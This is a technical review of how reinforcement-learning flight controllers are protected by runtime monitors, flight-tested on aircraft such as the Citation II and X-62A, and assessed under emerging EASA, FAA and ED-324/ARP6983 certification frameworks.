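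One hazard is the vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor draws in its own wake and loses lift. The monitor checks the aircraft every 0.1 seconds. In that time, at the assumed maximum accelerations, a faulty command could add 3.2 feet per second to the descent rate and 6.4 to the forward speed. In the study's example, this was enough to push a still-recoverable aircraft into the vortex ring state. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller early enough to allow for the worst possible command before its next check.

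Runtime assurance needed 848 software assurance activities in the initial development, less than 4% fewer than the 880 for the conventional design. The saving was larger for updates to the landing function, which could take up to seven times fewer activities because the monitor and backup stayed the same. This would suit learned controllers, which engineers may want to retrain often.

The counts probably overstate the initial benefit, because Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort, which they had not measured. They found their example boundary by fitting a formula to simulations of a simplified aircraft, so it could be wrong between the simulated points. They recommend research into ways to validate such boundaries, including formal methods.

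### Can automatic switchover be certified?

Rushby considers it impossible to certify a system that automatically switches from a conventional controller to an adaptive one after the aircraft is damaged. He also thinks pilots would never use a manual switch. He does not spell out why he rejects the automatic version, but his objection to damage assumptions applies to it. If engineers cannot list every kind of damage that calls for a switch, a computer can hardly recognise them all.

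His objection does not apply to Simplex on an undamaged aircraft, where the switch is in the opposite direction, from the unproven controller to the trusted one. He finds that arrangement attractive for improving trim and reducing gain scheduling. Conventional aircraft often have as many as 30 sets of gains, and a backup that only has to be safe could use far fewer.

Peterson and colleagues suggest a partial answer to Rushby's problem for damaged aircraft. The certified controller would meet every requirement alone, and the adaptive controller would be an optional last resort that the safety case does not rely on. Engineers would then not have to prove that the adaptive controller can fly a damaged aircraft, but they would still have to prove that the system never switches a healthy aircraft to it.

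### Handover, failed backups and repeated switching

A sudden change of controller can disturb the aircraft when it has little margin left. Suppose the learned controller is holding the elevator at 4 degrees and the backup commands 3 degrees in the opposite direction. The Citation's elevator needs 0.35 seconds to travel those 7 degrees. If all of that time counts as extra delay in the pitch example, the nose rises another 1.75 degrees, so the monitor must act before the angle passes 6 degrees instead of 7.75. Blending the two controllers' commands makes the change more gradual, but the handover has to start earlier. If the backup has an integral term, its accumulated error must also be reset at handover, or the backup may begin with a large, outdated command.

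A more basic objection is that the backup may not work in the state the aircraft has reached. A linear controller tuned for normal flight recovers poorly from a stall or a spin. Damage causes the same problem, as the last row of the pitch table shows. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) uses a backup that tolerates certain physical faults, and adds a second trigger based on uncertainty about the system's behaviour so that the aircraft can switch before it nears a limit. This works for the faults the designers considered, but Rushby's objection still applies to the rest.

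Frequent switching is another danger. If the learned controller regains command as soon as the aircraft is safe, it may push the aircraft back towards the limit. The repeated switching can then cause oscillation, even if each controller is stable alone. Engineers can prevent this by separating the thresholds, for instance by switching to the backup at 7.75 degrees and returning to the learned controller only below 5. They can also latch the switch, so the backup keeps control until a stated condition is met. Latching prevents rapid switching, but a single false alarm can then keep the learned controller out of command for a long time.

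### Inlets

Monitors and backup controllers have the least time to act in supersonic inlets. In Mondal and Jagtap's Mach 5 simulation, the sensor and valve delays estimated earlier would leave them at most 1.7 milliseconds to prevent unstart at a throttling ratio of 34%, and no time at 50%. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds, like the one in the NASA study, would be far too slow.

As with the policy itself, engineers could gain time by acting on throttle commands or leaving the suction on, but the thrust lost to suction may cancel the learned controller's benefit. They could instead design the backup to restart the inlet after an unstart. This may allow more time, but the aircraft would already have lost thrust on one side.

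## Flight testing

The first flight exposes a controller to effects the simulator left out, usually with a crew aboard. Test teams therefore increase the risk in small steps and decide before take-off what will end each test.

### The build-up

A team normally first takes its plan to a safety review board, which includes engineers and pilots from outside the project. The board reviews each hazard and what would limit it, and can demand more ground tests or a narrower range of speeds. The team then rehearses the flight in a simulator with the test cards it will use in the air. Each card lists the starting speed and altitude, the steps in order, the expected response and the conditions for stopping.

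Engineers next run ground tests with the aircraft parked. They check that a nose-up command moves the elevator in the right direction, that the software meets its timing deadlines and that the disconnect switch works.

The team first engages the learned controller in calm air, in the middle of the speed range and high enough to recover from a mistake. The pilot trims the aircraft so that the controller has almost nothing to do at first. The team starts with small commands and increases them in stages, watching for when an actuator reaches its rate limit. The team moves to other speeds, altitudes and flap settings only after these tests, and checks the recorded data before each step.

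This gradual approach works best when a controller behaves similarly in neighbouring conditions. A policy whose commands change sharply with small changes in its inputs may not, so engineers should map its commands between the planned test points before the flights. If the controller adapts online, two flights at the same speed and altitude can test different control laws.

### What ends a test

The simplest protection is a switch that returns the aircraft to its ordinary controls, but the pilot has to notice the problem first. If a fault rolls the aircraft at 15 degrees per second and the pilot takes two seconds to disconnect, it will have banked 30 degrees before recovery begins. That is manageable at 3,000 metres but could be fatal just before landing.

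Automatic limits act faster. A computer disengages the controller when the g-force, angle of attack or rotation rate reaches a threshold. As in any runtime monitor, the threshold needs enough margin to allow for delays.

Teams can also restrict the controller's authority. If the experimental system can command a roll rate of at most 5 degrees per second, the bank angle can change by only about 10 degrees during the same two-second delay. However, flights with restricted authority don't test how the controller behaves with more.

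A test should also stop when the response clearly differs from the prediction, even if the aircraft is in no danger. Until the team can explain the difference, it has little reason to trust its predictions for the next step.

### NASA's neural-network F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme put adaptive neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. The programme identified models of the aircraft in an early stage, but Emami and colleagues report that the flight controls did not make full use of them in the air. The next stage used direct adaptation, with networks that changed their weights in flight and added corrections to a conventional control law.

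Engineers simulated failures in software, for example by holding one tail surface still or changing how the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing) responded. The pilot could switch off the simulated fault, so engineers could study the effects of damage without damaging an aircraft.

The second-stage flights ran from 2006 to 2008. The network improved pitch control after simulated structural damage, but its results with control-surface faults ranged from slightly better pitch-rate control to occasional pilot-induced oscillation in roll. A plausible reason for the oscillation is that a jammed surface on one side of the tail makes pitch commands roll the aircraft too, and the pilot and the network then both try to correct the roll. A simulation without a pilot could not show that interaction.

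NASA started a follow-on project, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, in 2009. It aimed for adaptive designs that engineers could understand more easily and validate thoroughly.

### Online learning on a Cessna Citation II

Delft University of Technology and DLR have published much more detail about their flights on the university's Citation II. The journal paper *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) covers tests in November 2022 and August 2023. A companion paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024), adds flights from December 2023. The aircraft meets CS-25, EASA's certification specification for large aeroplanes, and the team calls the flights the world's first demonstration of online reinforcement learning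 in an automatic flight control system on this class of aircraft.

#### The method

The controller uses incremental approximate dynamic programming. It has no neural network and no training before flight, and it starts each trial without a model of the aircraft. It first estimates how changes in the controls affect the aircraft's motion:

Δx_next = F·Δx + G·Δδ

Here Δx is the latest change in the aircraft's state, Δδ is the change in control-surface position, and F and G are matrices estimated from flight data. Using changes instead of absolute values makes the estimates less sensitive to constant sensor errors. The flight computer updates F and G 1,000 times a second and gradually discounts old data. With the published setting for pitch, the estimates depend mainly on data from about the last quarter of a second.

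The controller then learns the cost of being off target. For a single error e and a single control surface at position δ, the cost of one step is Q·e² + R·δ², where Q and R set the balance between accuracy and control effort. The controller approximates the total future cost as P·e² and estimates P from recent data. The cheapest next movement is

Δδ = −[R·δ + γ·G·P·(e + F·Δe)] / (R + γ·G²·P)

where γ is the discount factor. The sign of G matters most for safety. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the term that should correct the error pushes the aircraft further off target.

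Konatala and colleagues chose this method over neural networks because it has few parameters, which engineers can interpret, and learns quickly on an ordinary flight computer.

#### Preparation and protection

The learned controller closes the inner loop, moving the elevator to follow a commanded pitch rate or the ailerons and rudder to follow a commanded roll rate. A computer generates the commands, and only one axis is active at a time. In the trials plotted in the papers, the commands stayed within about 2 degrees per second in pitch and 5 in roll.

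The team tested the controller in desktop simulation, first as a design model and then as the C code that would fly. It had also planned to connect the flight computer to a simulated aircraft, but the aircraft model was not available in a form that worked with the flight software. Engineers therefore moved on to the real Citation on the ground, where they checked the direction of the commands, the computing load and the data recording. Each control step had to finish within a millisecond, so the team had to optimise the learning calculations.

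To test robustness, Konatala and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the combination of modelling errors that degraded tracking most, then retuned the controller for that case. The pitch search allowed errors of up to 10% in elevator effectiveness and 5 centimetres in the position of the centre of gravity. These ranges suit a healthy aircraft whose model is slightly wrong, but the 10% limit is far smaller than the 70% losses of effectiveness in the simulated fault studies.

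The simulations also showed larger tracking errors at lower airspeeds, so the team varied Q with dynamic pressure. This is a form of gain scheduling, which online learning was meant to make less necessary.

The experimental fly-by-wire system was already certified for the aircraft. An engineer on board could engage, disengage or reset the controller from one laptop while another displayed live data. A watchdog compared the motion predicted by the learned model with the measured motion, so that the crew could intervene if the two diverged. The team first flew the model estimator alone, then added the learning of P, and finally added the control task.

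#### Results and failures

The three campaigns included 36 trials, at true airspeeds of 91 to 106 metres per second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres.

| Campaign | Pitch trials | Roll trials | Missed the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 0 | 15 | 2 |

In the first ten trials, the controller learned in stages. In the first successful pitch trial, the elevator made a fixed series of pulses for 20 seconds while the computer estimated F and G. The computer then held F and G fixed and learned P over the next 40 seconds. Finally, it held P fixed too and followed pitch-rate commands for another 40 seconds. Tracking was good, with slight elevator oscillations. A later trial with a higher Q tracked better but oscillated more, the same trade-off that Neumark found when changing the scale of a reward.

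Two pitch trials went wrong more dangerously. An earlier conference paper, *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024), explains that the computer had frozen estimates of G with the wrong sign. The controller at first commanded the aircraft in the wrong direction, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of normal flight. The team suspects sensor noise and delay, but without accurate sensor models it had difficulty checking their effect in simulation. The sampling rates may have contributed, since the sensors measured elevator position only 100 times a second while the estimator ran 1,000 times a second.

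Konatala and colleagues suggest running the estimator more slowly or penalising estimates with the wrong sign. Checking the sign of G before engaging the controller would probably have caught both cases. The designers would have to specify the direction of the elevator's effect in advance, which departs slightly from the aim of using no prior knowledge.

Roll was harder to control because the Citation slowly drifts away from level flight if nobody corrects it. During the learning pulses, the aircraft could drift too far before the controller took over. The team switched to more symmetrical pulses and shortened the learning period, but the computer froze the parameters before they had settled. All three roll trials with sequential learning failed to meet the specification.

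Continuous learning worked much better. After about 20 seconds of pulses, the computer kept updating the model and the control law in flight. Only two of the 26 later trials missed the specification, compared with five of the first ten. The team had also gained experience by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Encouragingly, the controller often kept control even when its estimate of G was inaccurate.

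The pass results warrant some caution, because the first trial counts as meeting the specification despite an "oscillatory response", and the summary describes tracking in words such as "decent" instead of comparing it with a numerical limit. The repeated trials are better evidence, because trials with the aircraft in the same configuration produced similar responses even though the computer erased everything it had learned after each one.

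#### Changing the aircraft during learning

The team used the landing gear and flaps as a safe substitute for damage. When the pilots set them before the controller engaged, the controller followed roll commands with the gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, but oscillated slightly at 40 degrees.

In December 2023 the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. The controller adapted successfully in all four trials in which they lowered and raised the gear or moved the flaps to 15 degrees and back, but it missed the specification in both trials in which the flaps went on to 40 degrees. The verification paper still treats adaptability as validated, and illustrates it with one of the 15-degree trials. The results support only the narrower claim that the controller can adapt to moderate changes. Flaps also extend gradually and on both wings at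 once, which is a milder change than most damage would cause.

The team left four of its 15 requirements untested: behaviour in turbulence, speed of response and overshoot, engine failure, and handling qualities. The controller left the aircraft at a slightly wrong attitude after manoeuvres because it tracked only rotation rates. It also added a small sine wave to its commands so that it could keep learning, which would cause needless movement on a routine flight.

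### The X-62A

In the best-known American flights, the learned agent was further from the control surfaces. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that later flew Singletary and colleagues' safety filter, in its Air Combat Evolution programme. Agents trained by reinforcement learning manoeuvred against another aircraft.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that these agents had the equivalent of a stick, rudder pedals and throttle. An F-16 is deliberately built with little natural stability, and its conventional flight control system turns the pilot's requests into movements of the control surfaces. The agents made the same kind of request. In Singletary and colleagues' tests, the commands were for g-force and roll rate, and the aircraft's own software converted them into actuator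 commands.

Search describes an agent as unlikely to succeed if it controls the aircraft's surfaces directly. That seems too broad, since learned controllers have moved the surfaces of small drones and of the Citation. But the Citation is a stable business jet, and flying it in a gentle test is much easier than flying an unstable fighter in a hard turn. The X-62A flights are therefore good evidence about learned guidance above a trusted inner loop, but weak evidence about replacing that loop.

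The VISTA X-62 first flew under AI control in December 2022. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023) reports that an AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours. According to the DARPA announcement carried by SpaceWar, four organisations supplied different algorithms, and a safety pilot was aboard. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, saving a year or more. A participant quoted by ADBR reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

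#### What protected the aircraft

Skipping a stage was reasonable mainly because the X-62A already had strong protection. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The aircraft received new computers for machine learning in 2022, but the core of the safety system stayed the same. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said every AI flight test had been rated low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

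That rating covers the agent, limits and pilot together, so it would not apply to the same agent in an aircraft without the trips.

The protection also let engineers change the agents quickly. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the participating companies, describes revising an agent's behaviour between sorties after talking to the pilots. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that rapid changes let researchers apply lessons within the same test period. Frequent retraining improves an agent efficiently, but it makes evidence about the agent hard to accumulate, because the count of flight hours starts again after each retraining.

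#### Later flights

In May 2024 the aircraft carried US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour under AI control (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight publicly signaled confidence, but one more uneventful flight adds little evidence of safety.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a test on the X-62A closer to the inner loop. Its SAFE system adjusts a baseline control law in real time, and the company says it can be added to any aircraft's control laws. The announcement contains no measurements of tracking or stability, so the test is hard to compare with the Citation results.

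In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor to follow the target (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, August 2026). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information, whereas a real sensor adds noise and can lose its target. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of about one in ten.

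That month, the Air Force used the same aircraft to test new safety rules designed to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that ground testing for both programmes took less than three months.

### VENOM

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, and the VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme extends AI control to standard F-16s. The modifications include an automatic throttle, because an AI agent cannot move the throttle lever by hand (King, 2025, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*).

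As is usual, pilots flew the modified F-16s first, starting in June 2026, to check that the new equipment worked properly. An agent took control about a month later, with a pilot in the cockpit to monitor it (Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

DARPA (2026) says the team automated the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and that the pilot can use a switch to move between human and AI control. Because the core software is unchanged, the evidence supporting the existing flight control system still applies. Engineers must also show that the new connection cannot send harmful commands to that system or prevent the pilot from disconnecting the AI. DARPA plans to use the aircraft to test several agents and, later, groups of aircraft flying together.

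### What a few dozen flight hours can show

A short flight programme is likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a fault occurs in one of every four engagements, there is a 90% chance of seeing it within eight engagements. The Citation's reversed estimates, for example, appeared twice in the first four trials. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 engagements has less than a 4% chance of appearing within 36 engagements.

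Flight hours cannot establish a low failure rate. By the rule of three, 30 hours without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below one failure per ten hours. The 36 Citation trials, at roughly 100 seconds each, add up to about an hour. Calm flights with healthy equipment, however many, also provide little evidence about performance in ice, in severe turbulence or with a failed sensor.

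Flight hours are more useful when engineers also use them to validate the simulator, by predicting a range for each response before the flight. Agreement across many different conditions makes the simulated hours more credible. In one such comparison, Konatala and colleagues found similar responses in simulation and flight, but their simulations had not led them to expect the reversed estimates. Agreement in one manoeuvre is therefore not enough to validate a simulator.

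Test teams also need to count every time a pilot or an automatic limit takes over. After a takeover, nobody can observe whether the controller would have recovered or lost the aircraft. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator, but if they leave it out of the record, better protection will make the controller look safer than it is. They also need the number of takeovers per hour to design runtime assurance. Seventeen hours without a takeover would support a rate no lower than about one in six hours, far from the one in 10,000 hours assumed in the earlier calculation.

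## Certification rules and the routes open today

A test flight needs permission only for a particular experiment, but to put a learned controller into service, a manufacturer must show that the design meets the airworthiness rules in every condition for which it seeks approval. By early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had final rules for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so an applicant would have to use the procedures for novel designs and negotiate with the regulator over much of the evidence required.

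### How regulators approve a novel design

An application starts with the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For a large aeroplane, most of these rules come from Part 25 of the US regulations or from EASA's CS-25. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the regulator adds special conditions, which must provide an equivalent level of safety. The applicant and regulator then agree on the means of compliance, which are the tests and analyses that will show that the design meets each rule. The FAA records these agreements in issue papers, and EASA records them in certification review items.

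A special condition for a learned pitch controller might require the aircraft to remain stable after any pitch command in the operating domain. The agreed means of compliance might combine phase-margin calculations, directed searches for failures and flight tests.

Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that the FAA's proposed special conditions for the airliner's system set take-off distances that allow for variation in the speed at which the nose lifts. The conditions can be this specific because the system, though automatic, is apparently not learned, and the FAA could name the quantity that might vary. A neural network could go wrong in any manoeuvre, so its special conditions would have to be broader and harder to test.

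Special conditions apply to a particular design, so the next applicant may have to negotiate again. Regulators sometimes turn frequently used conditions into general rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June 2026 FAA proposal to do this for large aeroplanes. A bill (Office of Rep. Nehls, 2026) would also require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers and creating stable policy on subjects that these papers often cover. Learned controllers have no record of repeated approvals on which to base such rules or policy.

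### EASA's proposals

EASA is writing general requirements first and will then adapt them to each part of aviation. The table shows its main documents.

| Date | Document | Learning methods | Human role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Mainly supervised learning | Assistance and human-AI teaming | Non-binding guidance |
| 10 November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Assistance and human-AI teaming | Comments closed in March 2026 |
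| 3 June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds advanced automation | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

Only EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a proposal for regulations. In September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reproduces EASA's announcement that a later extension will cover reinforcement learning.

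Until binding rules exist, applicants can use the concept papers to prepare. EASA says in Issue 02 that it may refer to the guidance in a project's certification review items. The aircraft examples in that issue are visual landing guidance, radio-frequency suggestions, automatic taxiing and an AI teammate for the pilot, none of which is an engine controller or a flight control law.

The "human role" column reflects EASA's classification of AI systems. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as helping people gather information or make decisions. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These AI levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E.

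An inner control loop is hard to classify under this scheme. A learned pitch controller that the pilot can disconnect seems to be Level 2, but it issues 100 commands a second, so the pilot can judge only the resulting motion and may have only a second or two to take over during a landing flare. If the controller is the only link between the stick and the elevator, the pilot cannot override it, and Level 3 may fit better. NPA 2025-07 would then exclude it because of the pilot's role as well as the training method.

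### The link to the EU AI Act

The NPA is also a response to the EU's AI Act, a general law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of these requirements, most of which do not apply directly to aircraft.

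EASA proposes detailed specifications for meeting the AI Act's requirements in the fields that Article 108 names, and intends to extend the framework to other fields. Manufacturers of aircraft controllers will therefore meet the Act mainly through aviation rules. According to the terms of reference in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA bases this work on Issue 02 of its concept paper, which largely predates the agency's thinking on reinforcement learning.

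### The W-shaped process

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which requires the applicant to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the resulting model meets its requirements on inputs that were not used in training.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification going up the other. In a 2020 project with the avionics company Daedalean, EASA added a second V for learning, which makes a W. The steps are roughly as follows:

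1. Engineers decide which system requirements the learned component must meet.
2. They collect and check the data, and separate the data for training from the data for testing.
3. They choose the network, the training algorithm and the measures of success.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify the trained model on data that played no part in training.
6. They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
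7. They verify the converted model and integrate it into the system.
8. They check the data and learning independently, then verify the requirements of the component and the whole system.

The process separates errors introduced in training from those introduced in implementation. If the trained pitch controller passes step 5 but the installed version fails step 7, engineers can look for a rounding or timing problem instead of retraining the network.

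*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA treats the description of the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The description does not restore the missing trace from requirements to weights. Engineers can use it to show that a command came from a state inside the domain. That is weaker than showing which requirement the command fulfils, because a command can be wrong even inside the domain.

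### What reinforcement learning would change

The W-shaped process relies on data to specify the desired behaviour, but in reinforcement learning the simulator generates the data and the reward function scores them. Judging by the blog summary, Proposed Issue 03 seems to account for this by requiring training scenarios, as well as data, to be correct, complete and representative.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list several objectives from EASA's earlier concept papers. The last column of the table illustrates how each might apply to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and its wording is not EASA's.

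| Objective | For supervised learning | Possible counterpart for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled | The simulator matches flight data, and scenarios cover the operating domain |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The model meets its performance targets on independent data | The policy meets limits on tracking error and control activity in a second simulator |
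| LM-03 | Training tools are qualified if the applicant relies on them | The simulator is credible enough for its test results to count as evidence |
| LM-04 | The applicant gives a numerical bound on errors with new inputs | The applicant bounds the failure rate over whole flights |
| LM-06 | Conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the model | The same, including timing and any internal memory |

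The reward in reinforcement learning has no direct counterpart in supervised learning, where each label gives the correct answer for one input. A policy can score well on the reward and still violate a requirement, for example by making the aircraft's nose bob rapidly. Engineers could check a reward by searching for such behaviours.

Applicants may not need to prove that the reward function is right. How training produced the policy matters less if tests and proofs establish enough about the frozen policy itself. It is harder to avoid relying on the simulator, because engineers normally use one to test the policy as well as to train it. An applicant who presents a million simulated landings as evidence relies on the simulator even if they make no claims about the training process.

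In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, Delft researchers Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) propose requirements specifically for reinforcement learning. The requirements depend on the algorithm's technical characteristics, the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. An applicant would have to justify the choice of algorithm, analyse its actions, agents, environment and hazards, and present evidence for each requirement. The researchers acknowledge that the framework is not a complete solution. It is aimed at air transport operations in general, so a flight controller would also need criteria for stability, delay and actuator limits.

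### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

DO-178C became the common basis for approving airborne software because both the FAA and EASA accept it. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is preparing an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard for airborne and air-traffic systems that covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The first issue is limited to offline supervised learning and to functions at Level C or below. It excludes models that adapt in operation, and leaves information security and human factors to other documents. Applicants still have to do a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment shows that the function requires Level A or B.

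The draft applies learning assurance to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. For a pitch controller, the constituent might include the sensor filters, the network and the limits on its commands. Assessing these together makes sense because a filter adds lag, so engineers cannot calculate the loop's phase margin from the network alone.

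After learning verification, engineers implement the constituent under the existing standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checks on individual software and hardware items cannot show whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one, so engineers have to check this after integrating the items.

The presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a stated level of error. This works for a network that reads runway signs, because testers can count its wrong answers, but it is not enough for a flight controller, whose small errors can add up to an oscillation. Extending the approach to reinforcement learning would therefore also require criteria for closed-loop behavior.

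In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. It still lists the standard as a draft and says the group will next meet on 7 December.

SAE International and EUROCAE plan to include reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard. Before that, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The committee will then have to agree on methods to fill those gaps.

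Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned that the delayed standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking. If EASA published requirements before the industry agreed on a method for meeting them, each applicant would have to propose its own.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts with individual applications and plans to develop general guidance from them. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours existing certification methods except where they are clearly inadequate. It recommends starting with less critical functions, and with uncrewed or experimental aircraft and cargo operations, where failures put fewer people at risk.

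The roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which is a frozen policy, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA intends to approve learned systems first. This rules out online adaptation in the early applications but does not in itself exclude a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The FAA has doubts about ED-324/ARP6983 because the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model, while the FAA wants more evidence about the installed model itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics the FAA has discussed with industry: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data.

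Sensitivity is easy to measure in a learned controller because engineers can calculate how steeply the policy's output changes with its inputs. Precision is harder to measure because the FAA defines it as how closely a model's output matches the expected output in the data, and reinforcement learning provides no expected elevator command for each state. An applicant could measure the aircraft's tracking error instead, but this depends on the simulated aircraft as well as the policy.

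An industry interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* also says that engineers verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology they use. The principle is reasonable, but nobody can observe a neural network's behaviour in every condition.

The FAA acknowledges in *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine-learning specialist's work, that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine-learning systems, but it has not yet replaced that approach with general rules. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on 28 September 2026.

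### What regulators have approved

The clearest US precedent is Recommended Cruise Level, a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins Aerospace developed it to replace a calculation that needed much more computing power. It is a Level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins first gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agreement applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. They also stress that being only part of a larger system did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

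The case shows that the FAA can accept evidence about a trained network under existing rules. It provides little evidence on whether a learned flight controller could be certified the same way, because the pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, and the recommendation does not move a control surface.

EASA has also used special conditions and certification review items for early applications, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. For slightly more critical systems, Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that machine learning can be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C, including one with a system that classifies runway signs. These demonstrations are not approvals, and no civil approval of a learned engine, inlet or flight controller is publicly known.

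### The Overarching Properties

Specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry developed the Overarching Properties as an alternative to long lists of development activities. An applicant would argue directly that the finished system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the stated behaviour correctly and completely describes the behaviour that people need.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as stated under foreseeable operating conditions.
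- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the stated behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

For a learned pitch controller, intent would cover the limits on overshoot, settling time and elevator movement, and the conditions in which they apply. Evidence for correctness could include closed-loop proofs, simulations and flight tests. The applicant would not need to trace each weight to a requirement, which is the main obstacle in DO-178C.

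Innocuity is harder to apply to a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can remove code that serves no requirement or show that it is harmless. A network has no separate unneeded part, because the same weights contribute to wanted and unwanted behaviour. One of Neumark's policies learned a false elevator limit that was visible in a map of its commands but was not held in any single weight.

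An applicant might argue that every weight helps to produce the required behaviour, so nothing falls under innocuity. The applicant would then have to show more under intent, because the requirements would have to rule out every dangerous behaviour. For example, a requirement for accurate tracking would also need a limit on control activity.

The Overarching Properties let applicants choose suitable evidence, but regulators need a consistent way to decide when an argument is strong enough. DO-178C has a fixed list of objectives, though it does not explain how each contributes to safety. Under the Overarching Properties, two reviewers could disagree about whether a million simulations and a proof on a simplified model are sufficient.

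### Combining process, properties and confinement

Applicants can also use a monitor and a certified backup to constrain a learned controller, as ASTM F3269 describes. The table compares this approach with the other two.

| Approach | What the applicant shows | Main weakness for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based assurance | Engineers developed and checked the controller carefully | A careful process can still produce a policy with a hidden fault |
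| Property-based argument | The finished controller behaves safely | Evidence about the closed loop depends on the aircraft model |
| Confinement | The monitor and backup keep the aircraft safe if the controller fails | The backup may lack the time, sensors or control power to recover |

The literature review that Christensen and colleagues cite concludes that no single method is sufficient at every assurance level. Combining methods is more promising because they can cover different weaknesses. Confinement is useful for the most critical functions because it may allow a lower assurance level for the network.

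If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, SAE's system-development guidelines, ARP4754, allow engineers to develop one to Level A and the other to a level as low as C. If the monitor and backup meet Level A, the learned controller could therefore be developed to Level C, the highest level that the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover.

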